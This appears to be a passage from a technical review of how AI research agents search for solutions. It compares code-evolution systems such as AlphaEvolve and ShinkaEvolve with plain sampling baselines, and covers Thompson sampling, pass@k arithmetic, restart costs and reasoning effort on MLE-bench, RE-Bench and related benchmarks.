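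Malena also used many techniques that few other runs tried. For example, with both GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, it arrived at a form of pseudo-labelling for the eye-disease task that no AiScientist, MLEvolve or Oneshot run used. But MLEvolve ranked alongside Malena for rare techniques and won far fewer medals, so unusual ideas alone don't explain Malena's success. Leaving ensembles until last is also standard practice on Kaggle, so a model could do it as a routine.

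Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, compared language models with programs designed for hyperparameter search. They used Karpathy's autoresearch task, in which each trial lasts five minutes. Some methods could change only 14 settings, such as learning rates and batch size, within fixed ranges. Others let a language model edit the training code freely. Each method had three 24-hour runs. The starting score was about 0.991 bits per byte (lower is better).

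| Method | Average trials per run | Average best score |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of the 14 settings | 568 | 0.9873 |
| Qwen3.5 27B chooses the 14 settings | 289 | 0.9904 |
| TPE, a classical search program, chooses the 14 settings | 317 | 0.9768 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B edits the code | 369 | 0.9910 |
| Qwen3.5 27B edits the code | 324 | 0.9814 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 edits the code | 302 | 0.9770 |

The last three rows compare models of different sizes using the same loop and a similar number of trials, which is close to the comparison that the MLE-bench experiments lack. The smallest model achieved almost nothing, while the largest did well with the fewest trials of the three. When a model can change anything in the code, the quality of its proposals matters a great deal.

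TPE did just as well as Claude Opus 4.6, though. It contains no language model. It estimates from earlier trials which settings tend to score well and tries more like them. Ferreira and colleagues count it as the winner, but a difference of 0.0002 is a small fraction of the variation between runs. Once people have listed the settings worth changing and chosen sensible ranges, a systematic search needs no further understanding of neural networks. With the same list, Qwen3.5 27B did worse than random choice, because it kept to a narrow set of similar settings. (The researchers had turned off the Qwen models' extended reasoning, so the result may understate what those models can do.)

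The best method combined the two approaches. A classical program, CMA-ES, proposed every trial. On 30% of trials, Claude Opus 4.6 saw the proposal and the program's current estimates, and could replace the proposal. The average best score was 0.9739. The language model brought knowledge of how such networks train, and CMA-ES kept better track of the results of earlier trials.

We can't tell from either study how much of Malena's success comes from the model's choices and how much from the number of experiments it ran. Brilliantov and colleagues fixed the hours but not the number of experiments. They also didn't test what happens when a weaker model, or random selection, picks the next change and the strong model only writes the code. Without such a comparison, the logs show that the model directs its own search, but not how much this improves the results.

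### Search inside a chain of thought

A model can also search before it runs any code. A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers, and often uses it to consider several options and their consequences. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, studied this in four-in-a-row, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board. They held a tournament among 27 models and collected 9,696 complete chains of thought from 14 of them. They then used GPT-5 to turn each one into a tree of the moves the model had considered, the replies it expected, and so on.

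Models that considered more moves tended to win more. GPT-OSS-120B, for instance, produced larger trees of possible moves and won more often at high reasoning effort than at medium effort. The number of first moves a model compared predicted its win rate. How far ahead it looked made no difference once the researchers accounted for that number. Counting both players' moves, the models' deepest lines averaged 1.8 moves, compared with four to six for human players in earlier research.

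The models also made little use of their lookahead. Suppose move A looks better than move B at first glance, but the opponent has a strong answer to A and none to B. A player who uses the whole tree picks B, while a short-sighted or "myopic" player picks A. Chen and colleagues fitted both kinds of player to the models' moves, and the myopic player gave better predictions for every model. When the two predictions differed and one was right, the myopic player's was right 1,236 times and the full-tree player's 512 times.

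To check whether the written reasoning caused the choice, the researchers deleted parts of it and had three of the models choose again. Deleting the concluding paragraphs and everything about the chosen move changed the choice in 32% to 60% of cases. When they put back only the paragraphs that assessed the move itself, the choice changed in fewer than 5% of cases. Also restoring the deeper analysis made almost no further difference.

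The study supports the objection that reasoning and search overlap, since comparing candidate moves in a chain of thought is a search, even though no program runs it. The finding about myopic planning is harder to apply to research agents. It comes from a single game, and the comparison with humans is rough because researchers had to infer people's search trees from their moves. The model in that game also can't try out a move before committing to it, whereas an agent with a shell can run an experiment and read the score, so it has less need to predict several steps ahead. If research agents were equally short-sighted, they would tend to make whichever change looked best at the moment, as AIDE's greedy rule does. Malena's shift towards ensembles late in a run could reflect planning over a longer span, or only a learned routine for finishing a competition.

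## Does elaborate search beat plain repeated sampling?

Brilliantov and colleagues found no significant difference between four search policies for coding sessions, but all four were simple rules. Code evolution uses much more elaborate ones. A language model repeatedly rewrites programs in a pool, and an automatic scorer determines which ones stay. Researchers can test whether the elaboration helps by comparing such a system with plain repeated sampling, which asks the same model the same question many times and keeps the best answer.

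### How code evolution works

The best-known system is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues introduced in *AlphaEvolve* (2025). A user gives it a description of the problem in ordinary language, a starting program, which can be very naive, and an evaluator, code that runs a candidate program and returns a score. In each round, AlphaEvolve puts some of the better programs it has stored into a prompt, a language model writes a changed version, and the evaluator scores it. If the new program works and ranks high enough, AlphaEvolve stores it and can use it in later prompts. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) likens this loop to natural selection, with the model supplying variation and the evaluator measuring fitness.

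A system that always picked the best program as the parent could soon fill its store with near-copies. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes two remedies. The system can divide its programs into "islands", populations that evolve separately. It can also use MAP-Elites, which groups programs by traits such as length or complexity and keeps the best of each group, so that a short program doesn't compete with a long one.

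AlphaEvolve's code is not public, so outside researchers mostly test open-source systems with a similar design. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, present one from the company Sakana AI. It also uses islands, and it gives each program on an island a weight:

w = σ( λ × (F − M) ) × 1 / (1 + N)

F is the program's score, M is the median score on the island, and N is the number of programs already made from this program. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and gives 0.5 for a program with the median score. The constant λ sets how strongly the rule favours high scores. A program's chance of becoming the next parent is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. The table shows an invented island of three programs, with λ set to 10.

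| Program | Score | Programs already made from it | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.60 | 9 | 0.062 | 12.6% |
| B | 2.55 | 1 | 0.250 | 50.5% |
| C | 2.40 | 0 | 0.182 | 36.9% |

Program A has the best score, but the system has already used it nine times, so the rule picks it only about once in eight rounds. AIDE's greedy rule would pick it every time.

Before ShinkaEvolve runs a new program, it also checks whether the code is nearly identical to a program already on the island, and if so asks a model whether the difference is meaningful. It can draw on several language models, and sends more requests to those that have recently produced improvements. Every few rounds, a model reviews the latest programs and writes advice for later prompts. Lange and colleagues tested the system on circle packing, which here means fitting 26 non-overlapping circles into a unit square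 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. ShinkaEvolve beat AlphaEvolve's result within 150 programs.

### Two plain baselines

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested whether elaborate search does better than simpler methods. Their simplest baseline, independent sampling, sends the model the same prompt up to 2,000 times, runs every program it returns and keeps the best.

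The other baseline, conditioned sampling, lets the model see earlier programs. It starts with 20 independent programs. For each program in the next generation, it picks three at random from those that ran successfully in the previous generation and adds them to the prompt with their scores. A poor program that runs is therefore as likely to appear in the prompt as a good one. After ten generations, the process starts again from nothing. The harness uses the scores only at the end, to pick the winner.

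Both baselines still make hundreds of scored attempts, so the comparison tests only whether careful selection of parents adds anything.

### Nine problems in mathematics

The researchers took nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. In each, a program outputs a list of numbers that proves a mathematical bound, and an evaluator checks it. Every method could spend up to $20 per problem on model calls and used a similar prompt with as few hints as possible. The baselines used Gemini 2.5 Pro. ShinkaEvolve used the same model and two cheaper ones from the same family, and its budget covered 500 to 800 rounds.

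| Problem | Better | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Conditioned sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
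| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest distance | lower | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles | higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing | higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

All the methods tied on two of the nine problems. On the other seven, conditioned sampling beat ShinkaEvolve four times and lost three times, while independent sampling won twice and lost five times. ShinkaEvolve's elaborate search therefore had no clear advantage over conditioned sampling, but it did somewhat better than independent sampling, which uses no feedback.

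ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, because running all three methods cost more than $70 each time. A few extra runs on circle packing show that a single run can be misleading. ShinkaEvolve found the 2.63598 packing in all three runs that began with a minimal program, but two of the three runs that began with the program from its original release, which arranges the circles in rings, ended with worse packings. Poor settings are a less likely explanation for the close result, because Gideoni did part of the work at Sakana AI, Lange helped with the ShinkaEvolve runs, and the researchers adjusted several settings whose defaults were not competitive.

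The comparison with AlphaEvolve is looser still, since its budget is unknown and probably much larger. Conditioned sampling matched or beat it on four problems, but no $20 method came close on the kissing number, the maximum number of equal spheres that can touch a central one of the same size. The record was 592 before AlphaEvolve raised it to 593, and the baselines reached 438. Gideoni and colleagues note that models often try to write down the positions directly and don't, at least at first, try to extend known constructions. A longer search that builds on good earlier solutions might well help here, but AlphaEvolve's extra budget or hints could also explain the gap.

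A small hint in the prompt let independent sampling match ShinkaEvolve's circle-packing result of 2.63598 with 1,000 programs. The hint was a ready-made function that finds the largest possible radii for given centres. The baselines were also faster, taking one to three hours per problem compared with about ten, because they can run many programs at once.

### Ten Kaggle competitions

Gideoni and colleagues compared the baselines with AIDE on ten machine-learning competitions from MLE-bench. Each method used Gemini 2.5 Pro and had 24 hours and one GPU. First drafts almost never ran without errors, so the researchers made the baselines slightly less plain by having the model debug each draft until it worked.

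Conditioned sampling beat AIDE on six competitions. By the researchers' count, independent sampling matched or beat AIDE on three, though the rounded scores show independent sampling ahead on only two. Conditioned sampling and AIDE would each have earned five medals, and independent sampling would have earned three. All five of conditioned sampling's medals would have been silver or better, compared with three of AIDE's.

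With only ten competitions and no error margins, a 6–4 split is close to a tie. AIDE is a fairly simple system, so the result is weak evidence about more complex ones. It suggests that AIDE's greedy rule adds little beyond showing the model some earlier programs that work. Independent sampling did worse in several competitions. In one, which involved identifying the author of passages from horror stories, its error score was 0.447, compared with 0.403 for conditioned sampling and 0.288 for AIDE.

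### The view that problem framing decides

Gideoni and colleagues argue, based on the mathematics, that the people who frame the problem largely decide how good the result can be. These people choose what the program must output and how the evaluator scores it, which fixes the set of possible answers before any search begins. This conclusion fits neither side of the dispute over search and reasoning.

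Their example is the uncertainty inequality, which concerns a function f and its Fourier transform f̂, a description of the same function as a mix of waves. The function must be symmetric around zero, and neither f nor f̂ may be positive at zero. Let A(f) be the smallest distance from zero beyond which f never becomes negative. Roughly speaking, A(f) and A(f̂) can't both be tiny, because some constant C satisfies

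A(f) × A(f̂) ≥ C

for every allowed function. Mathematicians want the exact value of the best such constant. Any particular function gives an upper limit for it, namely its own value of A(f) × A(f̂), so the task is to find a function for which this product is small.

A 2017 paper by Gonçalves and colleagues made the problem manageable by considering only functions of the form

f(x) = [ a₀H₀(z) + a₁H₄(z) + a₂H₈(z) + a₃H₁₂(z) ] × e^(−πx²), where z = √(2π) × x

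Each H is a Hermite polynomial, one of a standard family, and the numbers a₀ to a₃ can vary. These functions are their own Fourier transforms, so the product is A(f) squared. Requiring f to be zero at x = 0 fixes one of the four numbers, which leaves three to search over. Gonçalves and colleagues lowered the bound to 0.3523. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines used the same form and reached 0.3521. Since all four methods stopped at the same value, there is probably little left to find among these functions.

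Gideoni and colleagues then changed the form to use eight terms instead of four, which allows many more functions. They also rescaled the polynomials, because the leading coefficient of Hₙ is 2ⁿ. That is about 268 million for the last new term, H₂₈, and numbers that large make the calculation unstable. With these changes, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3482 on the same $20 budget. Going by the rounded figures, the further improvement of 0.0039 is roughly twenty times the 0.0002 that AlphaEvolve had gained by searching within the old form.

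Other work with AlphaEvolve supports this view. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that would guide the system to valid solutions. According to Gideoni and colleagues, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, which covers 67 problems, also found that a good formulation or a mention of the right theorem could determine whether AlphaEvolve improved a bound or got stuck.

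The uncertainty inequality is only one problem, however, and the new formulation still needed a search to find good coefficients. It is also unclear how much of the framing has to come from people. Adding more terms to a sum is an ordinary idea that a language model might suggest, but these systems must work with the evaluator they are given. Gideoni and colleagues say that nobody has yet observed such a system reformulating its own problem. Differences in framing can't explain why one agent beats another in a Kaggle competition, because the organisers have already chosen the data and the score.

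### Where the attempts go

Records of the searches help explain why simple baselines do so well. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) collected 121 runs, each with 100 rounds, of four code-evolution systems, including ShinkaEvolve, on 16 tasks in mathematics and competitive programming.

The best program at the end of a run usually had few ancestors. On the mathematics tasks, it was a median of six steps from the starting program, and most of the 100 rounds went into branches that contributed nothing to it. Conditioned sampling can produce a chain of that length, since it allows ten generations before it restarts.

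Pelleriti and colleagues had a language model label every change, and the most common label was tuning numerical settings. Changing a program's structure or adding an outside software library improved the score more often, but these changes were rarer. In the median run, about 30% of the lines added to programs were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage.

The researchers then tested whether a standard tuning program could do the same job. They applied Bayesian optimisation, which, like TPE, learns from earlier trials, to programs from the middle of the mathematics runs. With 24 evaluations per program, it matched or beat the evolutionary run's final result in 13 of 15 cases. On one Heilbronn problem, the run finished at 0.521, and tuning a mid-run program gave 0.886. Classical search programs also did well on Karpathy's autoresearch task. Once a program has a good structure,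 using a language model to adjust its settings may be expensive by comparison.

Pelleriti and colleagues also took 36 prompts that had each led to a new best score in a run and sent each one to the model ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but its new programs typically got 76% of the original score. The parent programs and advice in the prompt therefore accounted for a good part of the gain, and the rest may have been luck. Sampling more times from a reasonable prompt can also produce lucky results, without an elaborate search rule.

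### Evidence for a better search rule

Lange and colleagues compared methods on circle packing and reached the opposite conclusion from Gideoni and colleagues. Their weighted rule for picking parents beat both best-of-N sampling and a greedy rule, which improved quickly and then levelled off. Filtering out near-copies also helped substantially.

Their best-of-N baseline was weaker than Gideoni and colleagues' independent sampling, though. It always edited the same starting program instead of writing programs from scratch. If that program was the arrangement of rings that later misled two ShinkaEvolve runs, it could have worsened the baseline's results. *CodeEvolve* (2025) also reports an advantage from better design. This open-source system beat ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, on six of nine problems with matched budgets. As with ShinkaEvolve, the developers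 were testing their own system.

*FML-bench* compares agents more neutrally, on tasks closer to machine-learning research. In each of its 18 tasks, the agent must improve a published method in an area such as privacy, fairness or continual learning (learning new tasks without forgetting old ones). All six agents used GPT-5.4 and had 100 experiments per run, with three runs per task. The score is the improvement over the published method, as a fraction of the range from the worst possible result to the best.

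| Agent | How it searches | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | Tree search in four stages, with a journal kept by the model | 0.193 |
| Autoresearch | Keeps a change only if the score improves | 0.192 |
| AIDE | Improves the best script or debugs a broken one | 0.178 |
| OpenEvolve | Evolves several populations | 0.151 |
| The AI Scientist v1 | Lists ideas at the start and tries each separately | 0.132 |
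| AIRA | Monte Carlo tree search | 0.132 |

The most complex agent came first, but the simplest nearly tied with it, and Monte Carlo tree search came last by a small margin, so complexity didn't determine the ranking. The differences between agents were still large. The AI Scientist v1, whose ideas don't build on one another's results, was near the bottom, which fits the weaker results of independent sampling in the other experiments.

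The averages exaggerate how far apart the agents were on a typical task. Two of the 18 tasks, one on privacy and one on continual learning, account for about 80% of autoresearch's lead over AIRA. But AIRA also won the fewest head-to-head comparisons, which count every task equally, so those two tasks don't fully explain its low rank.

*FML-bench* compares whole strategies, because each agent kept its own prompts and its own way of remembering earlier experiments. A low rank for AIRA therefore doesn't show that Monte Carlo search is a bad rule. When Toledo and colleagues held the prompts fixed, Monte Carlo search did about as well as greedy search or slightly better.

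### Thompson sampling and failed runs

In *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents*, Au, Acherjee and colleagues (2026) changed only the selection rule. They used Thompson sampling, a method for choosing among options when their quality is uncertain, and found a clear benefit, though mostly in reliability.

In their version, the harness keeps a probability curve for each candidate script, which shows how good the script is likely to be on a scale from 0 to 1. The curve is a Beta distribution, with two numbers, a and b, that both start at 1. At that point the curve is flat, so every value is equally likely. To choose a script, the harness draws one random value from each curve and works on the script with the highest draw. It then gives the result a reward r, which is 0 for a crash and otherwise rises with the validation score up to 1. Finally, it updates the script's curve:

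a becomes a + r, and b becomes b + (1 − r)

The average of the curve is a / (a + b). Suppose one script has crashed three times, so that a = 1, b = 4 and its average is 0.2. Another has earned a reward of 0.8 three times, which gives a = 3.4, b = 1.6 and an average of 0.68. A third is untried, so its curve is still flat. Compared with the untried script, the one that crashed gets the higher draw 20% of the time, and the successful one 68% of the time. The harness therefore chooses failing scripts less often without ruling them out. As results accumulate, the curves narrow and the choice becomes less random.

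Au and colleagues compared AIDE with and without Thompson sampling on nine prediction tasks with tabular data, using the small model GPT-5-mini. Both versions had 20 initial drafts and differed only in the sampling. There were ten runs per task, each with two hours. With Thompson sampling, the number of runs that produced no result fell from 33 of 90 to 15.

That is a large reduction, but the starting point was unusually bad. In the same paper's experiment on debugging, standard AIDE with its usual five drafts failed in only 17 of 90 runs. If the two experiments count failures in the same way, Thompson sampling may mostly have removed failures that came with the extra drafts. (Those drafts did improve AIDE's scores overall.)

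Scores changed less than reliability did. When the researchers added Thompson sampling to MLEvolve, the new version did better on five of nine tasks, worse on three and the same on one, and most of the differences were within the noise. They suggest that better selection has limited effect because language models often write nearly the same program repeatedly, so it hardly matters which candidate the rule picks.

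Sharing information between branches helped AIDE more. In the debugging experiment, the harness kept a shared list of errors and working fixes and showed it to the model before each new script. All 90 runs then produced a valid submission, and the number of gold medals rose from 22 to 38. Like the improved operators in AIRA, this changes the information the model has when it writes a script, but not how the search picks the next one.

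### When the search rule matters

*FML-bench* offers a possible explanation for the mixed results. On some tasks, many small changes improve the score, so a greedy agent can keep making progress without exploring other approaches. On others, most changes fail, and progress may require a different approach that looks worse at first. A greedy agent discards such an approach, while a tree search or an evolving population can keep it long enough to develop it. When the researchers grouped the tasks by how often changes improved the score, autoresearch ranked first where improvements were common and sixth where they were rare.

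They used this idea to build another agent, AdaptiveSearch. It begins exactly like autoresearch. If a set number of experiments pass without progress, it takes several of the best versions found so far and develops them in turn as separate branches. Its average improvement was 0.208, compared with 0.193 for The AI Scientist v2.

The evidence for this explanation is still thin, because the researchers divided the tasks after seeing the results and tested AdaptiveSearch on the same 18 tasks that had suggested the idea. AdaptiveSearch's lead of 0.015 is also small compared with the variation between runs. The AI Scientist v2's score on the continual-learning task had a standard deviation of 0.339, and a shift of that size would move its overall average by 0.019.

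Still, the explanation fits the other experiments reasonably well. An elaborate rule helps little when a few rounds of feedback lead to a good program and the rest is tuning, as in much of the mathematics. It helps more when an agent keeps returning to a failing branch, or when only a long chain of improvements leads to a good solution, as may be true of the kissing number. Even then, the rule can only choose among the programs the model writes. A stronger model may also need less help leaving a failing branch, but Au and colleagues tested only GPT-5-mini because repeating their study with a frontier model would have cost tens of thousands of dollars.

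## How scores grow with more attempts and with more reasoning

Independent sampling, the simplest kind of search, relies entirely on making many attempts. The gain from each further attempt depends on how likely a single attempt is to succeed and how much that likelihood varies across tasks.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose an agent solves a task with probability p on any one attempt, and the result of one attempt has no effect on the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, two attempts both fail with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is the remainder:

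pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Moving the failure rate to one side and taking logarithms gives

ln(1 − pass@k) = k × ln(1 − p)

Since ln(1 − p) is a fixed negative number, the logarithm of the failure rate falls in a straight line as k grows. Each attempt removes the same fraction of the failures that remain. If p is 0.15, each attempt multiplies the failure rate by 0.85. After eight attempts the failure rate is 0.85^8, or 27%, so the agent succeeds 73% of the time.

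That result assumes every task in the benchmark is equally hard for the agent. Suppose instead that half the tasks have p = 0.3 and the other half have p = 0. The first attempt still succeeds on 15% of tasks on average, but later attempts add much less.

| Attempts | Every task has p = 0.15 | Half have p = 0.3, half have p = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| 2 | 27.8% | 25.5% |
| 4 | 47.8% | 38.0% |
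| 8 | 72.8% | 47.1% |
| 16 | 92.6% | 49.8% |

On the mixed benchmark, the agent soon solves nearly everything it can, and its score never passes 50% however many attempts it makes. Real curves flatten for the same reason. The agent solves the easier tasks in the first few attempts, and the remaining failures are increasingly on tasks where p is close to zero. If p is 0.001, even 100 attempts give less than a 10% chance of success. On such tasks, only raising p can help much, for example with a better model, better information in the prompt or perhaps more reasoning.

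### Repeated runs and longer runs on MLE-bench

Chan and colleagues measured this curve in 2024, counting each 24-hour run of AIDE as one attempt. They ran AIDE 16 times per competition with o1-preview and 36 times with GPT-4o. For a competition in which c of the n runs won a medal, they estimated

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs that all failed, so the fraction is the share of sets of k runs that contain no medal. With 16 runs and two medals, 3,003 of the 12,870 sets of eight contain none, so pass@8 is about 77%. The benchmark score is the average over all 75 competitions.

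With o1-preview, the agent won a medal in 16.9% of competitions with one run and 34.1% with eight. If its chance had been 16.9% in every competition, eight runs would have raised the score to 77%, so its chances must have varied widely between competitions. For example, both scores would roughly fit a benchmark where the agent wins a medal about half the time in a third of the competitions and never in the others. The real spread was surely smoother, but even eight runs left most competitions without a medal.

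Chan and colleagues also gave GPT-4o a single run of 100 hours and raised AIDE's limit from 500 candidate scripts to 5,000. The medal rate rose only from 8.7% at 24 hours to 11.8% at 100 hours. The agent won many of its medals in the first couple of hours and added the rest slowly.

Separate runs appear to have used the time better than one long run. Six 24-hour runs with GPT-4o reached 17.0%. Each extra run adds less than the one before, so four runs (96 hours in total) must have reached at least about 13.7%. But these pass@k scores count a medal from any of the runs, whereas the long run was scored only on the script AIDE judged best, and AIDE sometimes replaced a medal-winning script with a worse one.

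GPT-4o won medals in 9.1% of runs with no GPU, 8.7% with one and 10.2% with two, and these differences are within the noise. Chan and colleagues looked through several logs from the two-GPU runs and found no sign that the agent tried to use the second GPU, so the extra computing power couldn't have produced more attempts in those runs.

In 2024, eight attempts doubled o1-preview's single-attempt medal rate, but newer agents have more than quadrupled that rate with one attempt. *Praxist* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, won medals in 73.3% of the 75 competitions with Claude Opus 4.8, and that the Praxist harness won medals in 80.0% with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each figure comes from one pass over the benchmark, and better hardware and software libraries may account for part of the rise since 2024.

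Results from *ScienceFlow* suggest that repeated runs may also add less than they used to. The harness won a medal in at least one of three runs in 54 of the 75 competitions, or 72.0%. Its average for a single run, as *Pro² Agent* (2026) lists it, was 70.2%, so the second and third runs added less than two points. If both figures count the same runs, ScienceFlow won 158 medals out of the 162 possible in those 54 competitions, and none in the other 21. It had an almost certain medal in some competitions and little chance in the others, which leaves hardly anything for a fourth run to gain. (Brilliantov and colleagues measured a much lower medal rate for ScienceFlow on their 30 competitions, so its success may depend on the setup.)

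Time within a run made more difference. ScienceFlow had medal-winning results in 35 competitions after four hours and in 54 by the end. Some of the later medals may have depended more on a long training run than on many attempts. The developers present these figures as evidence that progress continues after four hours, and warn against treating them as a comparison at equal computing power. They didn't test whether six separate four-hour runs would have done as well as one long run.

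*Pro² Agent*, which has one model direct the research while a cheaper one writes and reviews the code, reached 76.0% with 48 hours on one A100. Its developers conclude that the agent keeps winning more medals when given more time. But they ran it only once at each time limit, so part of the gain could be luck. Extra time can also hurt results, as it did for the AIRA agents in their longest runs.

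### Agents and human experts on RE-Bench

Agents progress slowly over long runs, and more slowly than human experts. In 2024, METR compared the two on the seven RE-Bench tasks under several time budgets. According to *Technical Performance*, a summary by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), the best agents scored four times as high as the experts with two hours. With 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the agents, an eightfold rise in their relative score.

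A plausible explanation is that the agents' attempts resembled repeated draws, while the experts learned as they worked. An agent's speed gives it a large early lead, but if its later attempts are no better than its first, each adds less to the best score so far. An expert who spends the first hours working out why the code is slow will make better attempts afterwards. In the terms of the formula, p stays about the same for the agent and rises for the expert. (RE-Bench gives graded scores instead of a pass or a fail, so the formula applies only loosely.)

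AIDE's greedy rule may also have held the agents back, so the 2024 result doesn't show that the models themselves couldn't learn from their experiments. Stanford HAI notes that agents already matched human experts at some tasks, such as writing Triton kernels (small programs that run on a GPU), and finished them faster.

The models in that comparison are now old, and evidence on later ones is thin. A LessWrong post, *Why does METR score o3 as effective for such a long time*, discusses METR's early evaluation of OpenAI's o3, which did worse than other models on RE-Bench but scored best on METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete. One response was that the RE-Bench sample was too small to conclude much. The two-to-one ratio at 32 hours is therefore best treated as a fact about agents in 2024.

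### When to stop a run and start again

If an agent's progress slows, it may be better to end the run and start a new one. Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, worked out when restarting is better and tested this on 216 problems from Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests and judges the submitted programs automatically. The problems came from its three main difficulty divisions, and Codeforces published them after the models were released, so the models could not have seen them in training.

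The researchers compared three ways to spend up to $2 per problem:

- Independent samples, each of which is one call to the model that returns a complete program.
- One long run of SWE-agent, a harness in which the model can write, run and debug code in a terminal.
- Three separate SWE-agent runs, each with a third of the money.

A problem counted as solved if Codeforces accepted any of the programs. Independent samples solved more problems than either agent setup at every level of spending, with every model and in every division. They also solved more with the same number of model calls, up to the limit of 50, so the price of the agents' longer prompts can't explain the whole gap.

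Dong and Shigida used GPT-4.1 to classify what went wrong in the failed agent runs. The most common problem, at 19.3%, was an algorithm too slow for the task. In 7.4%, the agent kept making small changes to the same wrong approach, and in 7.0% it debugged ineffectively. A new attempt might start from a different algorithm.

To compare methods with different prices, they extended the pass@k formula. If one attempt costs c dollars and succeeds with probability p, a budget of B dollars pays for B / c attempts. The logarithm of the failure rate is then (B / c) × ln(1 − p). For a large enough budget, the best method is therefore the one with the highest value of

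−ln(1 − p) / c

In a hypothetical example, a call costs $0.05 and succeeds 10% of the time, while an agent run costs $1 and succeeds 60% of the time. The call scores 2.1 on this measure and the agent run 0.9. With $2, forty calls give a 98.5% chance of at least one success and two agent runs give 84%, although each agent run is six times as likely to succeed as a call.

Long runs are expensive because an agent's history grows. Each time the agent calls the model, it normally sends back the earlier commands and their output along with the latest step. If every step adds the same amount of text, the tenth call processes ten times as much as the first. The total text processed over q calls is proportional to 1 + 2 + … + q, which equals q(q + 1) / 2, so doubling the length of a long run roughly quadruples its cost. Caching makes repeated text cheaper, but Dong and Shigida found that even with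 caching on, cost grew almost with the square of the number of calls.

This gives a run a best length. Let π(q) be the chance that a run of q calls succeeds, and ζ(q) its cost. The cost-optimal length q* is the value of q that maximises

−ln(1 − π(q)) / ζ(q)

An agent should restart from scratch after q* calls. The table shows an invented case in which each call adds text that raises the cost of every later call by one cent, and the total budget is $8.20.

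| Calls per run | Cost of one run | Chance that one run succeeds | Runs within the budget | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $0.15 | 2% | 54 | 66% |
| 10 | $0.55 | 30% | 14 | 99% |
| 20 | $2.10 | 60% | 3 | 94% |
| 40 | $8.20 | 80% | 1 | 80% |

Ten calls is the best of these four lengths. Five calls are too few to get anything working, and beyond ten the cost rises faster than the chance of success. A single 40-call run is the most likely to succeed, but it costs as much as 14 shorter ones.

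Dong and Shigida's detailed measurements used Claude Sonnet 4 on a fairly easy problem that it solved just under 30% of the time with a single call. On that problem, SWE-agent had a finite best length but was still less cost-efficient than independent calls. They tested only one agent framework. They expect agents to keep their advantage in software engineering, where a model has to explore files and run tests before it can write a useful answer.

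The rule also assumes that the solver has a fixed chance of success on the problem. If a single call has no chance of solving it and an agent has a small chance, the agent is better however much more it costs. People usually don't know these probabilities in advance, and someone choosing one approach for a whole set of problems may do best by mixing methods.

Machine-learning research differs from programming contests in ways that mostly favour longer runs. In Brilliantov and colleagues' 24-hour runs, GPU time cost at least twice as much as model calls, so the growth in text costs mattered less. Restarting also throws away work the agent could have reused. A research agent has to choose among its results using an imperfect validation score, whereas a contest judge can identify a correct program for certain. There would still be a best run length, but c would have to include GPU time, and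 the best length would probably be greater.

### More reasoning per attempt

Instead of making more attempts, an agent can reason for longer within each one, which might raise p. Many models now have a reasoning-effort setting for this purpose. A run's length in hours is a poor measure of reasoning, because an agent may spend most of a day waiting for a network to train. The most informative test would hold total cost fixed and vary only how much of it goes to reasoning.

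In *AI4AI-Bench*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the effort setting on research tasks but did not hold the cost fixed. Each of the ten tasks starts from the code of a real research project that trains or modifies a model. The agent has four hours on one B300 GPU to improve the training algorithm, and can test its ideas on a quick substitute for the final score. The researchers then run the agent's code from scratch for up to 12 hours and measure the result. They convert results to a scale on which 0 is a model that has learned nothing, 0.1 is the original algorithm's result and 1 is perfect.

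The study tested the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The average score rose with each increase in reasoning effort, from 0.094 with reasoning switched off to 0.204 at maximum effort. But higher settings also led to more experiments, with the median number of evaluations rising from 4 to 16. The median cost of model calls per task rose from $1.69 to $34.60, so one exploration at maximum effort cost about as much as 20 without reasoning. The study doesn't show whether those 20 would have done better than the one.

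This is the opposite of what Brilliantov and colleagues saw in MLEvolve, where maximum effort left time for far fewer candidates. MLEvolve requests new scripts until time runs out, so slower answers mean fewer scripts. An agent in Codex decides when to finish, and agents that reasoned little probably finished early. The effort setting can therefore increase or reduce the amount of search, depending on the harness.

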